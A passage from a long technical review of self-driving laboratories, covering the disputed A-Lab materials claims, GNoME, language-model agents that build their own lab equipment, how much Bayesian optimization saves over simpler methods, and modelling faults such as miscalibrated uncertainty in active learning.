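People also loaded and refilled the powders, vials and crucibles, cleaned the sample holders and cleared faults. Szymanski and colleagues report an average exception rate of about 3.9% across all stations over a year and a half. When the automatic X-ray analysis fitted a pattern poorly, a person took over.

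### The dispute over A-Lab's materials

The original A-Lab paper reported 41 successes out of 58 targets and presented them as new materials. According to Chemistry World, the materials chemist Robert Palgrave raised objections soon after publication. He then reviewed the results with colleagues at Princeton and University College London. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), reports errors in the analysis of 35 of the 36 compounds that the original paper classed as full successes, and concludes that A-Lab discovered no new materials.

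The most common error, in 24 of the 36, concerned how the atoms were arranged. The Materials Project gives each element in a crystal its own set of positions, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The ordered and disordered versions count as different materials, and chemists had often known the disordered one for decades.

The predicted ordered crystal of magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak. The pattern matches a disordered blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that researchers have studied for years.

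For another target, a compound of lead, tin and antimony, the X-ray pattern could not have shown whether the product was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two crystals give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues consider the known disordered compound the more likely product. A better-trained network would not have helped, because the measurement lacked the information needed to tell the two crystals apart.

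Leeman and colleagues also found 18 cases in which the calculated pattern fitted the data very badly, often missing strong peaks. In eight cases, the structure used for the fit was not the one predicted. In three cases, the compound was already in the main database of experimental crystal structures.

Leeman and colleagues criticized how the X-ray patterns were read and, at an earlier step, how targets were chosen from a database that contains only ordered crystals. They did not dispute the choice of experiments, and were impressed that the software could propose reasonable synthesis routes from the literature. A misread pattern can still cause the loop to make a wrong decision, since the program stops working on a target once its analysis puts the target at more than half of the product.

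People also made some of the disputed judgements. When the automatic fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and counted a match as a success. The critics list this substitution among the errors because the disordered version was usually a known material.

About two years after the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published an *Author Correction* explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this work. The team also removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

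The correction accepts the criticism about novelty, but not all of the criticism about which compounds were identified. Leeman and colleagues had explained several patterns as mixtures of known compounds, whereas the re-analysis found that none of the 36 patterns could be fitted well without the target. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since the corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success.

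A crystallographer could have caught most of these problems by asking whether a known compound explained the pattern before accepting a new one. That requires searching the literature and noticing missing peaks, but not knowing how the neural network was trained. Machine learning expertise is more directly relevant to two narrower points, the compound accidentally included in the training data and the network's confidence score. The score is the share of 100 randomly thinned copies of the network that agree on an answer. The copies can all agree and still be wrong if the true structure is not among those they learned.

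### Campaigns on a supercomputer

A-Lab's team checked its targets against GNoME, a Google DeepMind database produced by a closed loop that used DFT calculations instead of furnace experiments. Amil Merchant and colleagues published it in 2023. They generated candidate crystals, partly by swapping elements in known ones, and trained graph neural networks to predict which would be stable. DFT then tested the most promising candidates, and the results went into the training set for the next round.

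The networks improved over six rounds. At first, fewer than 6% of the candidates they selected by structure were stable in DFT, and by the end more than 80% were. The campaign found 2.2 million crystals more stable than the known alternatives, and about 381,000 of them remained stable when also compared with one another.

The GNoME campaign involved no lab work, and machine learning was a large part of what people did. The team designed the networks, decided how to train them and built the methods that generated candidates. The loop was still limited by its reference calculations. Leeman and colleagues examined a small part of the GNoME database and noticed the same problem with ordered crystals. DFT treats every candidate as ordered, so further rounds of the same calculations would not have revealed the error.

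Other supercomputer campaigns leave the training to general-purpose software. Logan Ward and colleagues released one such program, Colmena, in 2021 and used it to search for battery electrolyte molecules on up to 65,536 processors. The user writes the code for each task, such as running a simulation or training a surrogate, and a rule for choosing the next task. Colmena then sends out the jobs, collects the results and retrains the surrogate. Jobs can crash, much as a robot can jam in a physical lab. The user makes the machine learning decisions in code before the campaign starts, as DP-GEN users do in its settings file.

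### Night repairs

A-Lab is still running, and an AI agent now interprets its results and proposes the next round of experiments. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the robots can't always recover by themselves when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out at night. When they can't, the work stops, and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the fault.

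Sisson says the humans' other jobs are to refine the machines, set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. The team has improvised some of the engineering, such as attaching a fake finger to let the robots start a commercial instrument they otherwise couldn't.

A later A-Lab campaign needed no algorithm to choose its experiments. *The Precursor Genome* reports 1,035 reactions between pairs of ingredients, compared with 88 in the earlier 17-day campaign. Its 46 ingredients, which cover 39 elements, form exactly 1,035 pairs, so the laboratory apparently tested every pair. The campaign was therefore automated but not a closed loop, and the main scientific decision was which ingredients to include.

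### Agents that build their own equipment

Most of this human labour goes into getting equipment to work, and in a system from late 2026, language-model agents do part of it. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to the instruments' control software. The agents built a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory where they could plan robot movements and check for collisions. They then refined the delicate movements on the real robots, using cameras and force sensors.

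This trial and error was too slow for a chemical workflow. Once a procedure worked repeatedly, an agent wrote it as a Python script, which ran without the language model unless something unexpected happened.

In the main demonstration, the agents prepared a 96-well plate to make quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The plate covered 48 combinations of pH and two ingredient ratios. An agent wrote the 236 commands for the pipetting robot, and a robotic arm carried the plate to be sealed and then to the plate reader. After eight hours at 60 °C, the brightest wells were among those with the highest pH.

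The agents planned this screen in advance, and no further experiment depended on its results. It therefore tested whether agents could set up and run an experiment, but not whether they could direct a campaign.

A second demonstration used an existing photochemistry platform, in which pumps push small packets of liquid through a lit tube. The agents used its documentation, photographs and control software to build a digital twin and a model of its 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes. An agent then calibrated the flow model on sensor readings and tested it on twelve runs it had not used for calibration. The predicted arrival times were within 1.4 seconds of the actual times, over journeys of 5 to 10 minutes.

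Here, even calibrating the pumps required some model fitting and the basic precaution of testing on held-out data. An operator who didn't understand that precaution might have trusted a calibration that worked only for the pump settings used to fit it.

The agents then ran ten photochemical reactions, varying the amounts of two ingredients and the time under the lamp. Seven of the runs were comparable, and their product ratios ranged only from 0.30 to 0.36. Bai and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the handling procedures and do not claim to have found an optimum.

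In a third case, a lamp-and-stirrer device had nothing to hold a vial in place. The agents designed a holder, 3D-printed it and had a robotic arm press it into its slot.

People set the goals, approved the plans and made the stock solutions for the quantum dots by hand. An operator helped find the working depth for a needle, which the cameras could not determine. Some instruments failed without reporting an error, so the agents could not tell that a step had gone wrong. The agents also repeatedly disagreed with one another, and people had to settle the disputes. Bai and colleagues did not measure how much engineering time the system saved, which they name as the next thing to find out.

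### Sorting the human work

The work in these campaigns divides roughly as follows:

| Campaign | Hardware | Domain science | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile robot | Half a day of setup, restocking every few days, about one fault per 200 samples | Choosing the catalyst and ingredients, checking the best mixture by hand | Setting up the optimizer beforehand |
| A-Lab, 17 days | Loading, cleaning and refilling, with exceptions at about 3.9% | Picking the 57 targets, analysing poor X-ray fits, regrinding samples, re-analysing the successes | Building the recipe and X-ray models beforehand |
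| GNoME | Keeping computing jobs running | Deciding how to generate candidates and run DFT | Designing and training the networks, a large share of the project |
| Self-Building Labs | Making stock solutions, helping with the needle depth, supervising the robots | Setting goals and approving plans | None reported by the users, since OpenAI had already trained the model |

No team published a breakdown of hours, so how the work was divided has to be estimated from rougher measures, such as A-Lab's list of author contributions. Five of the 16 authors worked on the algorithms that proposed recipes, interpreted X-ray patterns or chose follow-up experiments. Three built the hardware or assisted with it, including two of those five. Machine learning was a substantial part of building A-Lab, but the manual tasks that Szymanski and colleagues describe for the running laboratory all involve hardware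 or chemistry.

Hardware caused most of the recorded interruptions in the two robotic campaigns, but these were usually easy to fix. Errors in domain science were rarer but did more damage. A jammed rack stops A-Lab for part of a night, whereas the team lost its claim to have discovered new materials because it neglected disorder. King likewise lists physical grounding, hands-on experimental understanding and a sense of which questions matter among the areas where human scientists are still better than AI.

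People did almost all of the machine learning work before the runs, at the levels of configuring fits and designing methods. An AI that took over one of these finished laboratories could keep it running on the same kind of problem with little more than the ability to run a fit. A new kind of problem may need new models or new rules. Lee and colleagues describe the first generation of self-driving labs as confined to narrow domains and dependent on rules that people had worked out by hand. A-Lab's developers had automated the training of a new X-ray network for each new set of elements, but they had not given the software the option to regrind a sample.

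## How much does the learned model save?

An operator who knew no machine learning could still run a closed loop, as long as the method for choosing experiments didn't use a surrogate model. Parker's simplex worked this way in the 1970s. Such methods need more experiments, and how many more depends on the problem, the stage of the campaign and the method they are compared with.

### Two ways to count the saving

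Adesiji and colleagues use two measures. The acceleration factor (AF) is how many times fewer experiments the learning algorithm needs to reach a given result. The enhancement factor (EF) is how much better its best result is after the same number of experiments:

$$\mathrm{AF}=\frac{n_{\text{ref}}}{n_{\text{AL}}},\qquad \mathrm{EF}(n)=\frac{y^*_{\text{AL}}(n)}{y^*_{\text{ref}}(n)}$$

Here $n_{\text{AL}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ are the numbers of experiments that the active-learning campaign and a reference campaign need to reach the target, and $y^*(n)$ is the best result among the first $n$ experiments.

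The usual reference is random sampling, whose progress follows a simple formula. If $F(y)$ is the share of all possible experiments that give a result of $y$ or less, the typical best result $y_n$ after $n$ random experiments satisfies

$$F(y_n)^n=\tfrac12$$

The same campaign can have a large acceleration factor and a small enhancement factor. If a reaction's possible yields are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, one random experiment typically gives 50%, the best of 12 gives 94.4%, and the best of 69 gives 99%. A Bayesian optimizer that reaches 99% after 12 experiments therefore has an acceleration factor of 69/12, or about 5.8, and an enhancement factor of 99/94.4, or about 1.05.

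A random search needs 69 experiments for an even chance of hitting the best 1% of recipes, and 693 for the best 0.1%, regardless of the spread of yields or the number of settings. Extra settings hurt random search only because they usually make good recipes rarer.

The enhancement factor is a weaker measure than the acceleration factor for comparing algorithms. It can't exceed the best possible result divided by the median result when the comparison is with random sampling, a ratio of 2 in this example. It also changes when someone adds a constant to every result, so a property in degrees Celsius gives a different factor from the same property in kelvin. The acceleration factor has neither problem, but it depends on which target the researcher picks.

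### Results from 42 studies

Adesiji and colleagues found 111 studies of self-driving labs, only about 40% of which measured performance against a reference. Their survey covers 63 benchmarks from 42 studies, with acceleration factors ranging from 1.3 to 100 and a median of 6.

The lowest factor comes from a simulated problem with one setting, the synthesis temperature. Human experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best value, and Bayesian optimization needed 10. Factors tended to rise with the number of settings, but only loosely. The highest factor comes from the simulation of Ada's palladium films, which had four settings, while the two entries with ten settings have factors of 8 and 15.

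The enhancement factor rises early in a campaign, peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per setting (40 to 80 experiments for four settings), and then declines. It declines because the optimizer has little left to gain while random sampling keeps improving. The order of experiments hardly matters if a laboratory is going to test most of the space anyway.

Adesiji and colleagues also simulated campaigns on surfaces with a single peak. The optimizer took longer to find sharper peaks, but its lead over random sampling was also larger on them. Noise slowed the optimizer, especially on the sharpest peaks.

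The median of 6 combines results measured against different kinds of reference. In the review's table, the 19 entries that use random sampling have a median of 5, and the six that use a grid or a similar space-filling design have a median of about 35. These entries come from different problems, so they don't show that a grid is seven times worse than random sampling.

Some of the difference comes from what researchers count. One laboratory, Smart Dope, ran 150 space-filling experiments on quantum dots and then trained its optimizer on them. The best of the 150 had a light-emission efficiency of 151% (more than one photon out for each photon in), and the optimizer reached 158% in four more experiments. The table's factor of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, which leaves the training experiments out of the optimizer's total. With them included, reaching 158% took 154 experiments.

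The saving also depends on the target. In a search for tough 3D-printed structures, the saving over a grid was a factor of 18 with one target and 56 with another. Benchmarks often don't count the experiments people ran beforehand to find sensible ranges for the settings.

The choice of surrogate can also change the saving. For printed structures, three surrogates gave factors of 2, 4 and 8 over random sampling. For a set of 2,121 catalysts, Gaussian processes and random forests gave a factor of 10, and a group of simple linear models gave 5, so even a crude model can provide much of the benefit. More sophisticated methods save more. One that combines several length-scales needed 40% fewer trials than the standard way of fitting a single length-scale.

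### Methods that need no trained model

A grid tests evenly spaced values of each setting in every combination. With five values per setting, four settings take 625 experiments and ten settings take almost ten million.

Random sampling avoids this explosion, and the operator can stop it at any time. Latin hypercube sampling covers the ranges more evenly. It divides each setting's range into as many slices as there are experiments and uses each slice once, so the operator has to choose the number of experiments in advance. None of these three methods is a closed loop, because earlier results don't affect later choices.

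Classical design of experiments usually starts by testing planned combinations of high and low values of each setting, which shows how the settings interact. The chemist then fits a simple polynomial model and moves the ranges towards better results. Ordinary least squares is enough to fit the polynomial, and most chemists could do this without any training in machine learning.

The simplex method uses only the last few results to choose the next experiment, so it can get stuck on a minor peak. An evolutionary search keeps a population of recipes, drops the worst, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. It explores more widely than the simplex method but often needs many generations.

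Adesiji and colleagues collected several direct comparisons with Bayesian optimization:

| Problem | Alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskite solar-cell films, 85 real process conditions | Latin hypercube | The optimizer found four times as many good films |
| Gold nanoparticles, 30 real experiments | Random sampling | Random sampling never met the last of four goals |
| Printed structures, real tests | Grid | The grid needed at least 18 times as many experiments |
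| Conductive films, replayed from existing data | Evolutionary search | Evolution needed 20 times as many experiments |
| Concrete, replayed from existing data | Evolutionary search | Evolution needed 5 times as many experiments |

*Swarm Intelligence for Chemical Reaction Optimisation* (2025) proposes a method that competes with Bayesian optimization, but acknowledges that Bayesian optimization has often beaten changing one variable at a time and relying on experts alone. The simplex doesn't appear in the review's table, so its disadvantage is harder to estimate.

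Most of these comparisons probably favour the learned model, since the researchers who ran them were usually presenting a new optimizer or laboratory. Random sampling is also a weak baseline. A competent chemist using a classical design would likely do better, and the saving over that chemist could be well below 5.

### Sahinidis's objection

Nick Sahinidis, who studies optimization at Georgia Tech, argues in *Data-driven optimization* (2026) that laboratories rely too heavily on Bayesian optimization. Sahinidis accepts the method for problems with few settings and smooth responses, but says it struggles with tight budgets, dozens of settings, a mixture of numerical and categorical choices, hard constraints and noisy measurements, all of which are often found in real campaigns.

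Sahinidis proposes replacing Bayesian optimization with methods that divide the search space into regions and concentrate on the promising ones. The evidence is a comparison of 42 optimizers on 502 problems with 1 to 300 variables. Bayesian optimization solved about 9% of the problems within 2,500 evaluations, while branch-and-model (BAM), one of the proposed methods, solved 81%. Sahinidis also reports using a non-Bayesian solver to adjust six settings in a real campaign on perovskite solar cells.

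The gap between 9% and 81% is large, but it is weak evidence about laboratories. The test problems appear to be mathematical functions, since their number and range match a collection of such functions that Rios and Sahinidis published in 2013. They probably didn't include mixed choices, because The Optimization Firm's *Black box optimization test problems* lists its 267 mixed-integer problems in a separate collection. The budget of 2,500 evaluations also wasn't tight, since that many experiments would have taken the mobile robot in Liverpool about a month.

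For smaller budgets, BAM's vendor, The Optimization Firm, claims in *BAM Data Driven Optimizer* that BAM solves half its test problems in about 200 evaluations and that competitors need at least five times as many. The company sells licences for BAM and publishes Sahinidis's *BAM User Manual* (2026), so Sahinidis has a commercial interest in the claim. BAM's developers had also tested it on more than 500 public problems by 2023, so they may have tuned it to problems like these.

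*Synergizing chemical and AI communities for advancing laboratories of the future* (2025) describes Bayesian optimization as well suited to reactions with both categorical and continuous settings and little data. Its example is EDBO, a program from Abigail Doyle's group. The group turned a palladium-catalysed reaction into a computer game with 1,728 possible combinations of solvent, ligand, base, temperature and concentration. Adesiji and colleagues report that 50 expert chemists got yields 15% higher than the program's over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the program was ahead on average. Within 50 experiments, the program found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found.

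EDBO's developers described the solvents and other reagents by their calculated properties, and it might have done worse with a cruder encoding. We also can't tell from a game with five choices what would happen with dozens. No entry in Adesiji and colleagues' table has more than ten settings, so Sahinidis may well be right about very large searches. A fairer comparison would use laboratory data. *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose, with 16 tasks all drawn from physical experiments.

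Even if Sahinidis is right, an operator who switched to BAM would have different software to configure but would still depend on a learned model, because BAM fits small surrogates to parts of the search space. *An Empirical Study of Bayesian Optimization* (Merrill, Fern and colleagues, 2021) treats partitioning as one of two branches of Bayesian optimization.

### Choosing training data for a potential

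In a simulation campaign, the interatomic potential is itself a learned model, so the loop has to train one. Only the choice of training data can be simplified. The program can pick arrangements of atoms at random, or pick ones that differ from each other, instead of looking for those where the potential is uncertain.

Chepkasov and colleagues conclude that active learning often cuts the number of reference calculations by a factor of ten. They also complain that the field has no standard way to show that it beats a well-chosen random or diversity-based selection. The comparisons that do exist disagree:

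| Material | DFT structures selected | Energy error, random selection (meV/atom) | Energy error, active selection (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water | Up to 500 | About 0.3 | About 0.3, slightly higher |
| Water and several ices, trained from scratch | 50 | 11.9 | 2.2 to 6.6 |
| Water and several ices, fine-tuned | 100 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Carbon | 800 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| Silicon | 800 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
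| Sodium chloride | 800 | 3.2 | 0.7 |

The studies measured error differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

*Random sampling versus active learning algorithms for machine learning potentials* (Stolte, Daru and colleagues, 2024) compares selecting structures at random with selecting those on which a committee of eight networks disagreed most. Both methods drew from one long DFT simulation of liquid water at room temperature, and each was repeated ten times. Random selection did slightly better. Selecting by disagreement favoured distorted molecules, and fitting those made the potential a little worse for ordinary water. The committee's disagreement was also only weakly correlated with the true force error (0.31).

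Active selection did help with very small training sets. When trained on only 50 random structures, the potential let some water molecules come too close together, and using the committee to select structures prevented this. With 500 structures, random and active selection produced almost identical simulated liquids.

In *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels for training and fine-tuning machine-learning force fields*, Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026) tested selection from a more varied set of structures. They fine-tuned a potential trained only on liquid water to model several forms of ice. After 50 new structures, the average energy error on the hardest 1% of the test set was 104 meV per atom with random selection and about 10 with a committee. Selecting structures by how unfamiliar their features are takes less computation and only one network, and it matched the committee by 100 structures.

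The difference was even larger for a fine-tuned small version of MACE-MP-0. The average energy error was about 6,550 meV per atom with 50 random structures, varying enormously between runs, but only 5.4 meV per atom with 50 structures chosen by uncertainty. Nearly all of the original potential's error came from one dense, high-pressure ice, and some random draws probably contained too little of it.

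These two studies are compatible. Almost every structure in an ordinary liquid is typical, so random selection wastes little. Random selection misses important structures when they are rare, for the same reason it misses the best 0.1% of recipes.

The carbon, silicon and salt results show that selection can work without estimating the potential's uncertainty. *Dataset-aware entropy-maximized active learning for machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) describes each structure by a numerical fingerprint of how its atoms overlap and adds a structure only if it makes the dataset more varied. An operator could use such a rule without understanding neural networks, although a pretrained potential ran the simulations and was fine-tuned on the new data.

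The gain depended on the test. On structures from the varied dataset, energy errors were 2.9 to 10.1 times lower than with random selection. On an independent test closer to normal use, they were 1.4 to 4.6 times lower. For carbon, random selection gave a lower force error on the independent test, 40.5 against 61.9 meV/Å, because the varied dataset had too few ordinary structures. Replacing a fifth of that dataset with nearly undisturbed random structures closed about half the gap in force error and left the energy error almost unchanged.

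### Where a loop can do without a surrogate

A loop without a surrogate would do nearly as well when there are only one or two settings, when good recipes are common, or when the laboratory can test most of the possibilities, as A-Lab apparently did with its pairs of ingredients. Extra experiments also matter less when the equipment can run many in parallel and the ingredients are cheap. If an optimizer needs 40 experiments and random sampling needs 200, a robot with 96-well plates can run all 200 on three plates.

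The loss from not using a learned model is much greater when each experiment is slow or expensive and good recipes are rare. If random sampling had needed five times as many experiments as the mobile robot's eight-day search, it would have taken about six weeks. In the least favourable cases, such as Ada's films, a factor of 100 would make the campaign impractical. Grids and random sampling are probably also impractical for problems with dozens of settings, whichever side is right about Bayesian optimization.

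In simulations, random or diversity-based selection can replace uncertainty-based selection when the atoms stay in familiar arrangements, but it is riskier when the result depends on a rare phase or reaction. With any of these methods, someone still has to fit the potential. An AI that could not fit models could still run a simplex search in a laboratory, though it would need more experiments. In atomistic simulation, it could use only potentials that others had already trained.

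## Which modelling faults does an automatic loop miss?

A learned model saves experiments only while its predictions and error estimates are roughly right. A jammed rack stops the robot, but a wrong model does not stop the loop. The computer still refits the model, ranks the candidates and sends out the next job, and the log looks normal.

### Networks that agree and are all wrong

In the DP-GEN example, the program skipped DFT because the four networks predicted nearly the same force, about 1.00 eV/Å. If DFT would have given 1.50, every prediction was too low by a third. Disagreement measures only how much the networks' errors differ, so a shared error cancels out. The networks usually have the same design, cutoff distance and much of the same training data, so they can make the same error. For example, if a force depends on an atom beyond the cutoff, none of the networks can account for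 that atom.

*Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (2020) treated as known that disagreement between committee members measures the error on new structures. Later measurements of this relationship vary widely. In Stolte and colleagues' study of liquid water, the correlation between disagreement and true force error was only 0.31. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a test on chemical reactions in which the correlation was weak and changed from round to round. They also cite a test on defects in metals in which a committee of six pretrained potentials had correlations of 0.88 for energies and 0.70 for forces.

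How well a committee's disagreement tracks its error also depends on the quantity being predicted. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, found that disagreement about energies barely followed the true error for most molecules in one benchmark, while disagreement about forces did much better. They also tested committees whose members share most of one network, and found that large errors with low reported uncertainty were more common when the members' training sets overlapped, as one would expect if members trained on the same data make the same mistakes.

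Overconfidence also distorts Bayesian optimization. In the example with two measurements, halving the reported standard deviations would cut the expected improvement at $x=3$, next to the good result, from 0.16 to 0.035, and at the unexplored $x=10$ from 0.08 to 0.004. The expected improvement at $x=3$ would then be about eight times that at $x=10$, instead of twice. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A critical examination of active learning workflows in materials science*, warn that an overconfident optimizer keeps testing well-explored regions and neglects uncertain ones where measurements could be more informative.

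### Recalibrating the uncertainty

A model's uncertainty is well calibrated if its 90% ranges contain the true value about 90% of the time. The simplest way to fix poor calibration is to multiply every uncertainty by the same number. To find that number, the program takes some structures with known DFT forces and divides each true error by the reported uncertainty $\sigma_i$. If 90% of these ratios are below 2.5, it multiplies all later uncertainties by 2.5 to get the 90% ranges. This is conformal prediction, and it gives the right coverage on average as long as new structures come from the same source as the calibration structures.

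Rescaling was enough for the single water molecule, where the program only had to compare the uncertainty with a limit. But many loops choose their data by ranking structures by uncertainty, and multiplying every uncertainty by the same number can't change that ranking. Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025), in *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested this on lithium chloride with a pretrained potential. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.386 both before and after conformal prediction.

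They then let the multiplier depend on each atom's surroundings. A small neural network $q_\theta$ takes the features $X_i$ that the potential has already computed for an atom and returns a multiplier for it. Training minimizes

$$\sum_i w_i\,\bigl|\,q_\theta(X_i)\,\sigma_i-e_i\,\bigr|$$

where $e_i$ is the true force error and the weights $w_i$ emphasize large errors. The correlation rose to 0.589. The method gives up the formal guarantee of coverage in exchange for a better match to the errors.

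Ho and colleagues also simulated a catalyst surface, calibrated on the first three quarters of the run, and calculated DFT forces every 4 picoseconds in the last quarter. They divided that quarter into windows and checked whether the most uncertain structure in each window was also the one with the largest error:

| Window | Structures per window | Right by chance | Raw uncertainty | Recalibrated |
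|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 ps | 3 | 33% | 30% | 70% |
| 16 ps | 4 | 25% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 20 ps | 5 | 20% | 0% | 50% |

The raw uncertainty did no better than picking at random, so an active-learning loop would have gained nothing by using it here. The exact figures mean little, because the percentages suggest only about six to ten windows per row.

Recalibration needs known answers, but the loop uses the uncertainty estimates for candidates whose answers are unknown. Nair and Foppa therefore argue that recalibration can't guarantee better estimates where the loop needs them most. More encouragingly, when Ho and colleagues calibrated on surfaces without platinum and tested on surfaces containing it, the correlation still rose from 0.35 to 0.68. However, the pretrained potential's training data probably included platinum, so the test surfaces were only partly new to it.

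### Checking at random

Kang and colleagues describe a check that doesn't rely on the model's uncertainty. After the program accepts a predicted force, it still runs the reference calculation with a probability of, say, 5%. The random draw has to come after the decision and be independent of it. Otherwise the program would again check only the cases it had already flagged as doubtful.

Suppose the program accepts 1,200 steps and 60 of them, or 5%, break the error limit. The chance that 60 random checks miss every bad step is about $0.95^{60}$, or 5%. So if about 60 checks find no violation, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted steps were bad. Kang and colleagues prove a version of this bound that still holds when the program retrains on the results of earlier checks. An operator could use the bound without knowing anything about neural networks. But it can't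 rule out a rare, disastrous error, because showing that fewer than 0.1% of steps are bad would take about 3,000 checks.

### Data that are not a fair sample

An active-learning loop collects unusual cases on purpose, so its data don't represent the conditions in which the model will be used. Suppose 90% of a large pool of structures are ordinary, with a prediction error of 1 unit, and 10% are distorted, with an error of 10. The true average error over the pool is 1.9. If half of the structures the loop selects are distorted, the average error over its data is 5.5. Training on these data also minimizes the wrong average, because it gives distorted structures five times the weight they have in the pool.

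Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that remove this bias. If the program picks $M$ structures from a pool of $N$, and picked the $m$-th one with probability $q_m$, the corrected average of the errors $L_m$ is

$$\tilde R=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}v_m L_m,\qquad v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

When the pool is much larger than the selection, $v_m$ is close to $1/(Nq_m)$. In the example, ordinary structures get a weight of 1.8 and distorted ones get 0.2, which brings the average back to 1.9.

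The formula works only if every structure had some chance of being selected. A program that always takes the top-ranked candidate gives all the others a probability of zero. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing candidates at random with probabilities that depend on their scores, or occasionally picking one completely at random.

Knowing the formula isn't enough to know when to train with it, because its effect depends on the model. In a linear model, every data point affects the whole fit, so a cluster of odd points distorts predictions everywhere, and the weights help correct this. In a large neural network, a data point mostly affects predictions for similar inputs. Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction often did nothing for these networks or made them worse, because the bias happened to reduce overfitting. According to Nair and Foppa, nobody has tested such corrections systematically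 in materials science.

The error estimate is easier to fix. The operator can set aside a random sample from the intended simulation and never train on it. But a random sample contains few rare events. Chepkasov and colleagues describe potentials for 112 materials with test errors below 1 meV per atom for energies and 0.01 eV/Å for forces. For about 9% of these materials, the potentials still got rare events qualitatively wrong. The copper iodide potential missed a defect that forms spontaneously, and the one for silver gallium selenide predicted a stable arrangement that doesn't exist. Fixing both took about 300 more DFT calculations, which the program chose by favouring uncertain structures and penalizing those with implausibly high energies.

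Even a fair test of accuracy can mislead in a search for one good material. Nair and Foppa cite simulated campaigns that found many materials with large band gaps although the surrogate's overall accuracy hardly improved. An operator watching only the test error might have changed a loop that was working. They also describe a search for stiff perovskites in which Gaussian processes and random forests seemed to do equally well in a replay on existing data, and no better than random choice. In the real search, with new DFT calculations, the Gaussian process with expected improvement was clearly better. The existing data contained too few of the best materials to show the difference.

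### Wrong assumptions in the surrogate

A length-scale that is too long makes a Gaussian process understate its uncertainty in regions without data. For example, a length-scale of 3 raised the calculated chance of improvement from 31% to 92%. The program can test for this by leaving out each result in turn, predicting it from the others, and checking that about 95% of the results fall within two standard deviations of their predictions. With only a dozen results, even a good model will often have one miss, so the test is weakest at the start of a campaign.

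An operator can also easily blame the type of model when the fault lies in how it was configured. Nair and Foppa cite a comparison in which random forests beat Gaussian processes with one length-scale shared across all settings, but only roughly matched Gaussian processes with a separate length-scale for each. A laboratory that tried only the shared length-scale might have given up on Gaussian processes when it needed to change one option.

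Mistaking noise for signal has the opposite effect, because the fitted curve follows random scatter. Suppose a chemist measures $y=1.0$ at $x=2.0$ and $y=0.8$ at $x=2.1$, and the difference is only measurement error. With a prior mean of 0, a signal variance and length-scale of 1, and no noise term, the Gaussian process extends the slope between these points and predicts 1.73 at $x=1$, far above either measurement. With a noise variance of 0.02, it predicts 0.76.

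Repeating an experiment shows the scatter directly, as the mobile robot's control samples did. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that the noise also includes variation between samples and errors in the automatic analysis, so measuring the same sample twice would underestimate it.

The fault can also lie in how the candidates are represented. A model that receives only chemical composition gets the same input for diamond and graphite, so it treats the difference in their properties as noise, and more data won't help. One-hot encoding has the opposite problem because it represents similar solvents as unrelated. Nair and Foppa recommend composition for searches across many alloys and local atomic structure for training potentials. *ActiveFusion* (Evbarunegbe, Wa and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes active learning for molecules as strongly dependent on the representation.

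The faults need different levels of machine learning knowledge:

| Fault | Check | To notice it | To repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty too small or too large | Random reference calculations | Running a fit, if someone planned the checks | Configuring a rescaling |
| Uncertainty ranks candidates wrongly | Compare the ranking with true errors | Diagnosing | Designing, until a library offers a method |
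| Biased training data | Random test sample, plus the property of interest | Diagnosing | Configuring a mix of random and chosen data |
| Wrong length-scale | Predict results left out of the fit | Diagnosing | Configuring |
| Noise taken for signal | Repeat whole experiments | Running a fit, with laboratory knowledge | Configuring |
| Poor representation | Compare results for candidates the model treats as alike | Diagnosing, with chemistry | Configuring, sometimes designing |

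### Two repairs that became defaults

Some faults need an expert's attention only once. The arithmetic behind expected improvement, for example, fails when a candidate looks very unlikely to beat the best result. Suppose the best result is 1 and the model predicts 0.60 for one candidate and 0.61 for another, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their expected improvements are about $10^{-353}$ and $10^{-336}$. Standard computer arithmetic rounds both to zero because it can't represent positive numbers below about $10^{-324}$. The program normally searches for the best candidate by moving toward higher scores. Where every score is zero, it has no direction to follow and may return an arbitrary candidate, which the robot then tests as usual. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains that such flat regions become more common as the number of settings grows.

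In 2023, Ament and colleagues replaced the score with its logarithm:

$$\log \mathrm{EI}=\log h(z)+\log\sigma,\qquad h(z)=\varphi(z)+z\,\Phi(z)$$

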